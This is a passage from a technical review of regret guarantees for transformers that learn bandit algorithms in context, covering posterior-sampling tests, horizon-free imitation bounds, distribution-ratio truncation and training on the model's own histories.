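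These findings are compatible, because a model can handle one kind of shift and fail under another. The failure at longer horizons may come from the input format. Lin and colleagues' theoretical setup encodes the step number in each input, so a network that uses this encoding would receive unfamiliar inputs past the training horizon. Lee and colleagues left out position information but did not report bandit runs beyond the 500 steps used in training.

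The theorem assumes a fixed horizon and task distribution, so it does not cover a change in either. Good results over 200 steps are therefore no evidence about step 300, and a test has to run for as long as the model will in use.

### Whether trained models sample from a posterior

Different rules can earn similar rewards, so low regret does not prove that a model has learned Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues therefore examined the action probabilities. They derived two conditions that a posterior sampler must satisfy, whatever its prior.

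The first is sufficient-statistic invariance, which means that two histories with the same relevant information must lead to the same action probabilities. In a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, the relevant information is the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. Take the earlier pair of mirror-image tasks, in which the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4. If arm 1 has given one reward of 1 and one of 0, the probability that it is the better arm is

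$$\frac{0.7\times0.3}{0.7\times0.3+0.4\times0.6}=0.47,$$

whichever reward came first. A model that chooses arm 1 with probability 0.47 after one order and 0.55 after the other is not a posterior sampler.

The other condition is the martingale property, which requires the current probability of an action to equal the average of its future probabilities when the model's own predictions generate the future. After a single reward of 1 from arm 1, the posterior probability of arm 1 is 0.64. A second pull of that arm gives 1 with predicted probability 0.59, which raises the posterior to 0.75. Otherwise the posterior falls to 0.47. The probability-weighted average of these two values is again 0.64.

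Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and linear bandits. For each invariance test, they took histories from 5,000 new environments and either sorted each history by reward or replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average. For rewards of 0 or 1, they used only sorting. They then tested whether the average change in probability was zero for every action.

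The martingale test requires predictions of future rewards, which a standard decision-pretrained model does not make. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants with an additional output for rewards. One predicts the best action and its reward, and the other predicts the next action and reward in histories from Thompson sampling. For each test, they generated 5,000 continuations of one fixed history.

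| Model | Invariance tests failed | Martingale tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard decision pretraining | 56 of 56 | Not testable |
| Best action and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| Next action and reward | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

The two exceptions had p-values just below 0.1, compared with a failure threshold of 0.05. For the standard model, the largest p-value in any test was 0.0002.

Sensitivity to order is an obvious possible cause, since a transformer normally processes a history as a sequence. Chen and colleagues built versions for normally distributed rewards in which order could not affect the output. These passed the sorting test by construction but failed all the other tests.

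### What the rejections mean for regret

A model identical to the reduced expert would satisfy both conditions, so these failures show that the imitation error is not zero. They violate Lee and colleagues' Assumption 1, which requires an exact match after every history. The failures do not measure how much reward the models lose.

With 5,000 pairs of histories, a tiny effect can produce an extremely small p-value. Suppose sorting changes an arm's probability by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The p-value is then about $10^{-45}$. If each changed choice lost a full unit of reward and did not affect later choices, the loss over 200 pulls would be only 0.4.

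The errors may also occur on histories that the model would almost never encounter. If 25 of 50 pulls gave a reward of 1 and all orders are equally likely, the rewards appear in ascending order about once in $10^{14}$ histories. For normally distributed rewards, the replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 in training. A change in the output shows that the model is wrong about the original history or the altered one, but not which one.

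The invariance test can also miss large errors because it averages over environments. For example, sorting the history drastically changes the choices of a model that always chooses whichever arm appears last. But if the five arms are interchangeable, the model chooses each arm 20% of the time both before and after sorting, so the average change is zero and the model passes. Any model that treats interchangeable arms alike will pass. The failures on ordinary five-armed bandits therefore also indicate that the trained models treated some arms differently.

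*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) directly measured how much a transformer's action distribution changes when the evidence is reordered without changing the posterior. In tasks where the transformer gathers evidence within a budget, the total variation distance was about 0.015. This is a different kind of task, but the result shows that a violation of invariance can be small.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with normally distributed rewards, the variant trained on Thompson sampling histories had regret very close to Thompson sampling's, although its action probabilities differed on histories it had not generated itself. The standard decision-pretrained model showed a visible gap from Thompson sampling in both regret and action probabilities. So a detectable imitation error does not always come with a loss of reward.

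One reason is that many errors in the action probabilities add little regret. If two arms have mean rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, a model that chooses the better arm half the time earns on average only 0.004 less per pull than a model that chooses it 90% of the time, even though the total variation distance between their action distributions is 0.4.

### What an experiment can establish about the bound

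An experiment can show that a particular network, trained on particular data, does much better than the bound guarantees. This would not refute the theorem, because an upper bound is consistent with any smaller loss. Nor would it show that the exponential term is unnecessary in general, since the two-model class does need exponentially many histories.

Exponential growth would appear in the amount of training data needed to reach a longer horizon. A plot of regret against the distribution ratio $R$ is a poor way to look for it, because regret cannot exceed $T$ and so must level off however large $R$ becomes.

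A more informative experiment would train the same network on, for example, 10,000, 100,000 and a million histories, and record the step at which each model's action error first exceeds a chosen limit. In the counterexample, each tenfold increase in data moves that point three or four steps later. If it moved hundreds of steps later in a real network, the network would be generalising far beyond the histories it had seen. Lin and colleagues used 100,000 histories throughout, so their results cannot show how that point changes with more data. Lee and colleagues varied the amount of data in their grid navigation task but kept the horizon fixed. Performance was worse with 10,000 samples than with larger datasets, among which it was similar.

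Testing can also provide a guarantee of its own. Suppose a developer runs the finished model on $N$ new simulated tasks from the intended distribution and calculates the regret in each from the arms' true mean rewards. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true average regret is at most

$$\text{measured average}+T\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

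For $T=200$, $N=500$ and $\delta=0.05$, the added term is about 11, and with 100,000 simulated tasks it is below 1. By comparison, Lin and colleagues' theorem, applied to their decision-pretraining experiment, allows a gap of up to 774,000. The guarantee from testing contains neither $R$ nor the covering number, and anyone who can simulate enough tasks to train the model can usually simulate enough to test it.

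Like the test, this guarantee applies to only one trained model, one horizon and one distribution of tasks, and it is available only after training. The theorem can guide the choice of training data beforehand.

### Measuring the error on the model's own histories

Regret measures how much reward the model loses, but not when or why it goes wrong. Finding that out requires comparing the model's action probabilities with the reduced expert's on histories the model itself generates, because a low training loss does not guarantee accuracy on those histories, as Wang and colleagues warn. The flawed copy has zero error on almost any uniform dataset, but on its own histories it is wrong at every step of the second half.

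A practical test could run as follows.

1. Draw several hundred new tasks from the intended distribution and let the model play each one for the full horizon.
2. At every step, calculate the reduced expert's action probabilities for the history the model has produced. For algorithm distillation, this means running the source algorithm's rule on that history. For decision pretraining on a simple bandit, it means calculating each arm's posterior probability of being the best.
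3. Calculate the total variation distance between the two distributions, and average it over tasks to get an error $e_t$ for each step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on new histories from the context algorithm.
5. Plot both error curves against the step number, together with the running total of $e_t$ on the model's own histories and the regret of the model and the expert.

If the two error curves stay close, the change of histories does little harm up to that horizon. If the error on the model's own histories rises above the other curve, the model is probably reaching situations that its training data did not cover. For the flawed copy at $T=200$, both curves are essentially zero up to step 100. Then the error on its own histories jumps to 1 while the error on uniform histories stays close to zero, and a single simulated task is enough to show this.

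The running total also limits the loss. As in Ross and colleagues' bound, let $u$ be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert finishes the task. Then

$$\text{expert's reward}-\text{model's reward}\;\le\;u\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t.$$

In the two-armed task $u=1$, because Thompson sampling returns to the good arm immediately after a wrong pull. The copy's errors add up to 100, and it loses exactly 100. In general $u$ can be as large as $T$. With $u=T=200$, an average error of 0.01 per step gives a vacuous bound of 400 on the loss, while with $u=1$ the same error gives a bound of 2. Forcing an unusual action in simulation and letting the expert finish the task gives a rough estimate of $u$, but it measures a typical loss rather than the largest possible one.

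The shape of the curve indicates what will happen at longer horizons. If $u$ stays constant and $e_t$ levels off above zero, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to $T$. To keep it at the order of $\sqrt T$, the error has to fall roughly like $1/\sqrt t$, which means about 0.07 at step 200. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a finite set of $k$ possible tasks. If the model earns at most $\Delta$ less than the ideal rule at each step, and its actions provide at least $\kappa$ of information for telling the true task from any other, its regret is at most of order

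$$\Delta\,T+\frac{\log k}{\kappa},$$

apart from logarithms of $T$. A small but persistent reward deviation therefore allows linear growth in regret, and the second term is the price of identifying the task.

### Limits of the measurement

Sampling noise in the posterior calculation can be mistaken for model error. If a program estimates the best-arm probabilities for five arms that look alike from 10,000 posterior draws, even a perfect model will show an error of about 0.008. A million draws reduce this to 0.0008.

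Rare failures are harder to detect. If none of 500 simulated tasks shows a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. It also helps to inspect the worst runs individually, since an average over tasks can hide them.

Comparing only the most likely actions can miss differences between the full distributions. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, the distilled model matched the reference's top action most often but put less probability on optimal actions, which is consistent with learning from a teacher that spreads its choices. If the deployed model samples its actions, it will choose optimal ones less often.

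A model with a large action error can still have low regret. In Wang and colleagues' experiments over 100 steps, trained transformers had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, partly because they explored less. Conversely, a model with zero action error is only as good as the expert it imitates. When actions are continuous, as in pricing, a model trained with squared error learns to choose the posterior mean of the optimal action. Wang and colleagues construct cases in which this rule stops learning and has regret proportional to $T$ in every task. Sampling from a posterior over discrete arms normally avoids this problem, but the risk is a good reason to plot regret alongside action error.

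For complex tasks, the posterior may be impossible to calculate, but in a simulated bandit one can still record the optimal arm and measure the model's average log loss, $-\log \mathrm{Alg}_\theta(a^*\mid D_{t-1})$, on its own histories. For an exact posterior sampler, this average never increases from one step to the next, because additional observations cannot make the optimal arm harder to predict on average. A rise larger than the sampling noise therefore shows that the model has an imitation error. A falling loss does not rule out such an error, since the model may still be learning more slowly than the posterior would.

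## Tightening the analysis on the same data

Even when the training histories come from the expert and $R=1$, trained models lose far less reward than Lin and colleagues' bound allows. For algorithm distillation, a different proof closes much of this gap. It uses the same data and training objective, but measures the distance between whole trajectories instead of summing distances at single steps.

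### One distance for the whole trajectory

Foster and colleagues study how to imitate an expert whose actions depend on the current state. A learning algorithm's actions depend on the whole history, but if we define the state to include the history, the algorithm becomes an ordinary policy and their results apply. This works even though the task is hidden, because the distribution of the next reward, averaged over tasks, depends only on the history and the action, and is the same for every algorithm that doesn't know the task.

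In algorithm distillation, the product of the label probabilities in a record is the probability of its whole sequence of actions, so the square-root argument for maximum likelihood works on complete trajectories. Let $P_\theta$ and $P_E$ be the trajectory distributions of a model and the expert. For a finite class $\Pi$ that contains the expert, the argument gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

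$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\theta},P_E)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward lies between 0 and $T$, so the gap is at most $T$ times the total variation distance between the trajectories, which never exceeds $D_H$:

$$\text{gap}\le T\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The $T^2$ proof counts a loss of up to $T$ for every wrong action, but the total loss over a trajectory is at most $T$, however many wrong actions it contains. A bound that uses the whole-trajectory distance counts this loss only once.

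The table gives the number of training trajectories each bound requires if the complexity term is 100 and the old bound's constant is 1.

| Horizon | Gap below $T$, old | Gap below $T$, new | Gap below $\sqrt T$, old | Gap below $\sqrt T$, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 4 million | 200 | 800 million | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 200 | 100 billion | 200,000 |

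With 100,000 trajectories, the new gap is 4.5% of $T$ at every horizon. If the distilled algorithm is Thompson sampling on five arms, the sum of the gap and the expert's own regret bound stays below $T$ from the fifth pull onwards. With the old bound, this holds only from $T=7$ to $T=15$. In the light example, the old bound is 588 with the explicit constants from its proof instead of a constant of 1. The new bound is 2.7, while the wrong model loses 0.01 on average.

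### How much a random expert costs

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks faster with $n$:

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{8\,T\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This covers UCB if it breaks ties by a fixed rule. The proof uses the probability that the model and the expert ever choose different actions. They share the same history until they first disagree, so this probability is the same under the expert's trajectories as under the model's. Switching from one to the other therefore adds nothing to the bound, and errors do not compound. In the light example, the bound drops again, to 0.35.

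Such a fast rate is not possible in general when the expert is random. For any $n$ and $T$, Foster and colleagues construct a decision process with three states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every imitation method, even one that can query the expert during training, has a gap of at least order $T/\sqrt n$ with probability at least 1/8. The new bound's dependence on $T$ and $n$ therefore cannot be improved in the worst case, and keeping the gap below a fixed amount of reward can require on the order of $T^2$ trajectories.

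Many problems are easier than the worst case. Foster and colleagues also prove a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{T\log n\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices matter. At each step, one takes the difference between the expected remaining reward before and after the expert picks its action, assuming the expert also finishes the task. $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the average squared differences. In the two-armed task with one informative pull, Thompson sampling chooses at random only once, at the first pull, when both arms are equally good. So $\sigma^2=0$, and the gap shrinks roughly like $1/n$ although the expert is random.

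More generally, if a single action never changes the expected remaining reward by more than $\tilde u$, then $\sigma^2\le\tilde u^2T$ and the first term grows only like $\sqrt T$. However, $\tilde u$ can be large even when the expert is capable, because the definition counts gains as well as losses. For example, if pulling one arm reveals which arm is best, that pull can increase the reward in many later rounds.

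### The class must not grow with the horizon

The new bound is smaller than the old one by a factor of order $T$ at any class size, but about 200 trajectories are enough at every horizon only if $\log|\Pi|$ stays fixed. If a model has separate parameters for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the gap is of order $T^{1.5}/\sqrt n$. Transformers share their weights across steps, which helps, but the networks that Lin and colleagues construct still get larger with $T$. For LinUCB, the number of trajectories needed for a gap below $T$ is still large, although it falls from order $T^{5.5}$ to order $T^{3.5}$.

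For an infinite class, the covering number replaces $|\Pi|$ and the constant 2 becomes 6. For the network that Lin and colleagues trained at $T=200$, under the same assumption about its hidden layers as before, guaranteeing a gap below $T$ requires about 160 million trajectories instead of 1.4 trillion. They used 100,000, so the guarantee for their distillation experiment is still vacuous.

Foster and colleagues' own experiments show both the horizon-free behaviour and its limit. They trained networks to imitate an agent in a simulated walking task and another in the Atari game Beamrider, for horizons from 50 to 500. They rescaled rewards so that the expert's total stayed at about 1. Regret hardly changed with the horizon in the walking task and fell slightly in Beamrider. (Without the rescaling, a constant regret here means a loss proportional to $T$, as the bound allows.)

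In a third task, a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order. Regret did rise with the horizon, although the model used the same weights at every step. The norms of the expert's weights also rose, which suggests that longer sequences required a more complex model. A car-driving task showed the same pattern, but milder. None of these experts learns during a task, so the experiments test the effect of the horizon on imitation but not on in-context learning. Distilling a bandit algorithm is probably closer to the bracket task, since the model has to keep track of a growing record.

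### Why decision pretraining is different

In decision pretraining, the labels are not the actions in the history. For a given bandit, every label is the same arm, so the square-root argument can fail completely.

Suppose the history says nothing about which of two arms is better. The reduced expert gives each arm probability 0.5, while a wrong model gives arm 1 probability 0.6. For one label, the square root of the likelihood ratio averages 0.995. Two independent labels would lower this to 0.990, and more labels would eventually expose the error. But if both labels always name the same arm, the average is

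$$\tfrac12(1.2)+\tfrac12(0.8)=1,$$

and with three identical labels it is 1.015. The argument gives no upper limit on how often the wrong model wins.

Giving each label a weight of $1/T$ repairs the argument without changing which model has the highest likelihood, but the factor $T$ returns:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\big[D_{H,t}^2\big]\le\frac{2\,T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_{H,t}$ is the distance between the two action distributions at step $t$. The average is over training histories, so a regret bound still has to account for the different histories at deployment. There are two ways to replace $R$ with something smaller, but neither works in every case.

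### Truncating the ratio

$R$ can be huge because of a few histories that the expert almost never produces. Truncation sets these aside. Let $e_t$ be the model's total variation error at step $t$, and let $W_{t-1}$ be the weight of the history before that step, as in the change of measure. Choose a limit $M$, and let $p_M$ be the probability that the weight exceeds $M$ at some point in the expert's trajectory. Where the weight is at most $M$, the expert's average error is at most $M$ times the training average. Elsewhere the error is at most 1 per step. Therefore

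$$\mathbb E_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}\Big[\sum_t e_t\Big]\le M\,\mathbb E_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\Big[\sum_t e_t\Big]+T\,p_M.$$

Training controls the mean squared error, so applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the first part gives a better factor of $\sqrt M$. For the reward, one can again use the fact that a trajectory loses at most $T$ in total, so the discarded histories cost $Tp_M$ and not $T^2p_M$:

$$\text{gap}\le T^2\sqrt M\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+T\,p_M.$$

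Suppose the context algorithm copies the expert, except that it never takes one action that the expert takes in one task out of a million. Then $R$ is infinite, so the original theorem gives no useful bound. With $M=1$, only the trajectories containing that action exceed the limit, so the second term is 0.0002 at $T=200$.

Truncation does not help when the ratio is large on typical histories. For the expert that pulls the best of five arms with probability 0.9, the ratio of a typical 200-step run against uniform histories is about $10^{99}$, so $M$ would have to be at least that large. In the two-armed task, every trajectory of Thompson sampling has a ratio of $2^{T-1}$, so any much smaller $M$ makes $p_M=1$ and the bound vacuous. No proof could give a better bound for that task without restricting the model class, because detecting the flawed copy of Thompson sampling takes exponentially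 many uniform histories.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues study the same kind of tail probability under the name "coverage profile". One of their inequalities gives an easy check. If $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the context algorithm's trajectories from the expert's, then for $M>e$

$$p_M\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log M-1}.$$

A total divergence of 0.01 with $M=7.4$ gives $p_M\le0.01$, which means a loss of at most 2 units of reward at $T=200$. Simulated expert runs estimate $\mathrm{KL}$ well, but not $R$. For a divergence of 1, however, even $M=10^{43}$ only bounds $p_M$ by about 0.01, so the check is useful only for data very close to the expert's.

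### What coverage results would change

Chen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a different pair of distributions, the training data and the trained model. It bounds the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least $N$ times less likely under the model. In algorithm distillation, a response would be a complete trajectory. If $\mathcal N_\infty(\alpha)$ is the covering number when log-probabilities of whole responses may differ by $\alpha$, then for $N\ge8$ this probability is at most of order

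$$\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N_\infty(\alpha)}{n}+\alpha\right\}+\frac{\log\mathcal N_\infty(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon appears only through the size of the class. The first term falls as $N$ grows. The second term counts models at a very coarse accuracy, so most of the detail in a rich class does not affect it.

This does not replace $R$, because it gives no information about histories outside the training distribution. Good coverage also does not guarantee low regret. A model that imitates the expert in one task out of ten and pulls the worst arm in the other nine gives every expert trajectory at least a tenth of its proper probability, so it has perfect coverage for $N>10$ but very high regret. Coverage matters when someone can draw $N$ attempts and keep the best, as Chen and colleagues do with language models, but a deployed bandit algorithm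 gets only one attempt.

The paper explains why the regret proof should use Hellinger distance. Even for a class with a single parameter, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which the learned model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data is at least $T/(4n)$ with probability at least 0.25. Converting this divergence into a reward gap would give a bound of order $T^{1.5}/\sqrt n$, which would undo half of the saving in the power of $T$. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage did not.

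### Measuring the ratio on the posterior

The distribution ratio compares complete histories, including details that are irrelevant to the decision. Thompson sampling needs only the posterior. If the trained model also depends on the history only through the posterior $Z_{t-1}$, so does its error, and one can change measure on the posterior alone:

$$\mathbb E_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}[e_t]=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}\big[w_t(Z_{t-1})\,e_t\big],\qquad w_t(z)=\frac{\Pr_{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}(Z_{t-1}=z)}{\Pr_{\mathrm{Alg}_0}(Z_{t-1}=z)}.$$

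The new weight $w_t(z)$ is the average of the old weights over all training histories with posterior $z$. Averaging cannot increase the mean square, so the new ratio is never larger than $R$.

In the two-armed task, the posterior gives each arm probability 1/2 of being the good one before the first pull, and it gives the good arm probability 1 afterward. Each arm is the good one half the time, whether the histories come from Thompson sampling or from random choice, so all the weights are 1 and the ratio falls from $2^{T-1}$ to 1. The condition on the model also excludes the flawed copy.

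With noisy rewards, the exact posterior can contain more information than one would expect. Take the mirror-image tasks in which the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4. If arm 1 has $a$ more wins and $b$ more losses than arm 2, the odds that it is the better arm are

$$\left(\tfrac74\right)^{a}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b}.$$

Different pairs $(a,b)$ always give different odds, so the exact posterior determines the difference between the two arms' pull counts. After 200 pulls, this difference is usually above 150 for Thompson sampling and rarely above 50 for uniform choice. The ratio on the exact posterior is therefore still extremely large.

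Rounding the posterior to the nearest percentage point solves this problem. By step 200, both algorithms have almost always identified the better arm, so the rounded posterior is nearly always 0 or 1 and the ratio is close to 1. But the model's error must be nearly the same for all histories with the same rounded posterior. If the error can differ among such histories by up to $\eta$, the bound on the reward gap grows by up to $T^2\eta$. At $T=200$, this increase is below $T$ only if $\eta<0.005$.

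Ordinary transformers do not satisfy the exact condition, because trained models change their action probabilities when irrelevant details of the history change. One would have to build the condition into the model, for example by giving it only the posterior as input, or bound $\eta$ on the histories that Thompson sampling produces. A small average $\eta$ on training histories is not enough, because the flawed copy would also have one.

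### When no model matches the expert

The horizon-free bound for distillation assumes that the model class contains the expert. Suppose it doesn't, and the closest model is at Hellinger distance $\varepsilon$ from the expert over whole trajectories. Rohatgi and colleagues show how much each training method can amplify this misfit. Let $W$ be the largest ratio of the expert's probability for any action to a model's. The table shows the term that the misfit adds to the gap, without constants.

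| Method | Added to the gap |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | $T^{1.5}\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\log W/\delta}$ |
| Maximum likelihood on separate parts of the data, then a comparison of the resulting models | $T^{1.5}\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\log W}$ |
| Maximum likelihood with the expert's probabilities mixed into the model's | $T^{1.5}\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\log(Tn)/\delta}$ |
| $\rho$-estimator | $T\,\varepsilon$ |

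For ordinary maximum likelihood with $T=200$, $W=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee is vacuous once $\varepsilon^2$ exceeds about 0.0001. The $\rho$-estimator's guarantee remains informative for any $\varepsilon$ well below 1. The estimator compares each model with every other model on whole trajectories and picks the one that does best against its strongest alternative. It replaces the logarithm with a bounded function of the likelihood ratio, so a single very unlikely trajectory cannot determine the choice. Using it to search over all the weights of a large network is impractical, but choosing among ten finished models takes only 100 comparisons, and the second method in the table uses it for that choice.

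Rohatgi and colleagues prove that step-by-step methods cannot avoid a factor of order $T$ on $\varepsilon^2$, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses an example with separate parameters for each step and $\varepsilon^2=2^{-T}$. The resulting error is minute at long horizons, so the example does not show that the factor causes noticeable losses. They also prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor very far for a simple class of sequence models. That result does not cover learners that can see the expert's probabilities.

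In distillation, such access is common because the source algorithm is usually a program. It also allows a direct check. An inequality inside Foster and colleagues' proof holds for every model in a finite class at once, whether or not the class contains the expert:

$$D_H^2(P_\theta,P_E)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_E(\text{trajectory }i)}{P_\theta(\text{trajectory }i)}+\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

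The environment's probabilities cancel, so the first term is the model's average shortfall in log-likelihood compared with the source algorithm. A shortfall of 0.01 per trajectory, whatever its cause, adds at most $0.1\,T$ to the gap.

Imperfect training can reintroduce dependence on the horizon even when the class contains the expert. Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size can leave a coverage error of order $T/(n\log N)$ in a simple class of sequence models. Some inputs produce gradients that grow with the sequence length, so a step size small enough to be stable on them is too slow for the others. In the same setting, dividing each averaged gradient by roughly its own norm gives a bound with no explicit dependence on the horizon.

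## Changing the training data or the prediction target

No proof can rule out the flawed copy of Thompson sampling from a realistic number of uniform histories. The alternatives are therefore to change the histories, reweight the labels, or train the model to predict something other than the best action.

### Adding complete expert trajectories

With a share $\alpha$ of complete trajectories from the reduced expert, $R$ is at most $1/\alpha$, so the data-dependent part of the gap that Lin and colleagues prove is at most

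$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{R\,L}{n}}\le T^2\sqrt{\frac{L}{\alpha n}},$$

where $L$ is again the complexity term. A dataset with only the $\alpha n$ expert trajectories would give the same value. If a tenth of 100,000 trajectories come from the expert, the other 90,000 add nothing to the guarantee, although they may help the model in practice by showing it unusual situations.

Even a small share of expert histories greatly reduces the ratio. For a deterministic expert, five arms and 200 steps, replacing 1% of the uniform histories with expert ones reduces $\sqrt R$ from $8\times10^{69}$ to at most 10. The other factors in the bound don't change, so with $n=100{,}000$ and $L=100$ the bound on the regret gap is still about 12,600, compared with a maximum regret of 200.

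Mixing requires running the reduced expert, here Thompson sampling. This involves a posterior calculation, and decision pretraining was attractive because it avoids that calculation. A developer who can run Thompson sampling can also distill it. Mixing offers no better guarantee than distillation, which has $R=1$ and the horizon-free analysis.

A low-regret algorithm that needs less compute could replace the expert. For example, the expert might pull the worse of two arms with probability 0.05 at every step, while a substitute might pull it more or less often.

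| Substitute's probability of pulling the worse arm | Its regret compared with the expert's | $R$ over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (uniform) | 10 times | $3\times10^{51}$ |
| 0.1 | 2 times | 240 |
| 0.025 | Half | 158 |
| 0.005 | A tenth | $5\times10^{29}$ |

A substitute that explores about as much as the expert brings $R$ down to a few hundred. The substitute with the lowest regret is a poor choice because its histories rarely contain as many pulls of the worse arm as the expert's do. UCB also has low regret, but it would make $R$ infinite. The choice of substitute should therefore depend on how often it tries each arm, not on its regret alone.

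### Training on the model's own histories

Ross and colleagues proposed a different remedy for ordinary imitation learning, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches. Wang and colleagues apply this idea to in-context learning. Their method requires simulated tasks with known optimal actions, but it does not require running the reduced expert.

1. In each of the first 50 iterations, draw new tasks and generate histories with a fixed decision function $f$. Label every step with the task's optimal action and update the model.
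2. From iteration 51, generate only a third of the histories with $f$.
3. Let the current model act in the remaining tasks and keep the histories it produces.
4. Label every step of both groups with the optimal action and update the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the updated model until iteration 130.

Generating histories with the model is slow because every action requires another run of the network. Each mixed iteration therefore uses 960 histories, 640 of them from the model, while each early iteration uses 96,000. To save time, the early iterations draw on a fixed pool of a million samples. The histories start at 20 steps and lengthen to 100 during training.

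For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained models only on histories from $f$ for all 130 iterations. On 128 new tasks, the models that also trained on their own histories had clearly lower regret after iteration 50. This held for linear bandits and a stock-ordering problem, and for 20-armed bandits with Lee and colleagues' network design. Final regret was similar when $f$ supplied 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories in the mixed phase, but worse at 90%. Final regret was also similar when $f$ was UCB or an equal mixture of UCB and Wang and colleagues' own function.

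The paper's choice of $f$ makes the comparison harder to interpret because $f$ uses knowledge of the task. It takes the optimal action and adds noise with probability $\min(1,2/\sqrt t)$, which is 20% at step 100. In the bandit, the noise shifts the arm's number by one or two, so a history with pulls of arms 8, 9, 11 and 12 suggests that arm 10 is best, whatever the rewards were. This breaks the compliance condition, and the clue disappears when the model chooses its own actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from unlearning a reliance on this clue, rather than from better coverage of the model's histories. The runs with UCB do not resolve this question, because they also included a mixed phase.

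The flawed copy of Thompson sampling shows what the method can achieve in principle. Suppose the model class contains one such copy for each possible switching point, and training on 100,000 uniform histories returns the copy that switches to the bad arm after pull 20. When this copy acts, its history contains the mistake next to the correct label, so a single history is enough to rule out this copy and every copy that switches earlier. The next iteration may return the copy that switches after pull 21, and so on. At $T=200$, at most 180 such rounds leave only Thompson sampling, provided each round finds a model with the highest likelihood. Achieving the same with uniform histories alone would require exponentially many of them.

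### Whether the accompanying bound is informative

Proposition 3.2 in Wang and colleagues' paper gives a guarantee for this kind of training. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the model that generated the histories, $\hat\theta$ the model after training on them, and $\kappa$ the share of histories from $f$. Then the loss of $\hat\theta$ on its own histories is, with high probability, at most its training loss plus a statistical error and

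$$c\,\kappa\,T\,W_1\big(P_f,P_{\hat\theta}\big)+c\,(1-\kappa)\,T\,W_1\big(P_{\tilde\theta},P_{\hat\theta}\big).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that histories must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $c$ depends on how sharply the loss can change when the history changes a little. Wang and colleagues note that $c$ may be very large for a transformer and that they intend the bound as an illustration.

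These terms are added to the training loss, whereas $\sqrt R$ multiplies the imitation error. They stay finite for histories of bounded size, even if the model can reach histories that $f$ never produces. However, a perfect fit no longer makes the bound small.

For the two-armed task with one informative pull, let the distance between two histories be the number of pulls in which they differ, and let the loss be the probability of choosing the bad arm. In a class that contains the flawed copy, changing one pull can raise the loss from 0 to 1, so $c$ is at least 1. Before step $t$, uniform histories differ from those of Thompson sampling in an average of $(t-2)/2$ pulls, which adds up to about 9,850 over 200 steps. With $c=1$ and $\kappa=1/3$, the first term is about 3,280. Regret cannot exceed 200, so the bound is vacuous, even though this term is far below $\sqrt R$, which is about $9\times10^{29}$,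 and grows like $T^2$ instead of exponentially.

The first term is also proportional to $\kappa$, whereas the measured regret hardly changed between $\kappa=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.66$. One can avoid this term with the same argument that limits $R$ for whole expert trajectories. A share $1-\kappa$ of the training histories comes from $\tilde\theta$, so an average over that model's histories is at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times the average over the mixture. If $e_t$ is the final model's total variation error at step $t$, then

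$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\hat\theta}[e_t]\le\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\text{mix}}[e_t]+T\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_{\tilde\theta},P_{\hat\theta}\big).$$

With $\kappa=1/3$, the first factor is 1.5. Multiplying the left side by $u$, the largest loss from one wrong action, gives a bound on the lost reward that contains neither $R$ nor the distance from $f$.

The result now depends on the distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\hat\theta$, which Wang and colleagues assume is small but do not prove. They argue that training will not oscillate if the model class is rich enough, because the best prediction after a given history is the same whichever algorithm produced that history. This argument requires unlimited data and a model class that contains the ideal rule. It also requires an $f$ that is not given the task, which rules out the $f$ in their main experiments.

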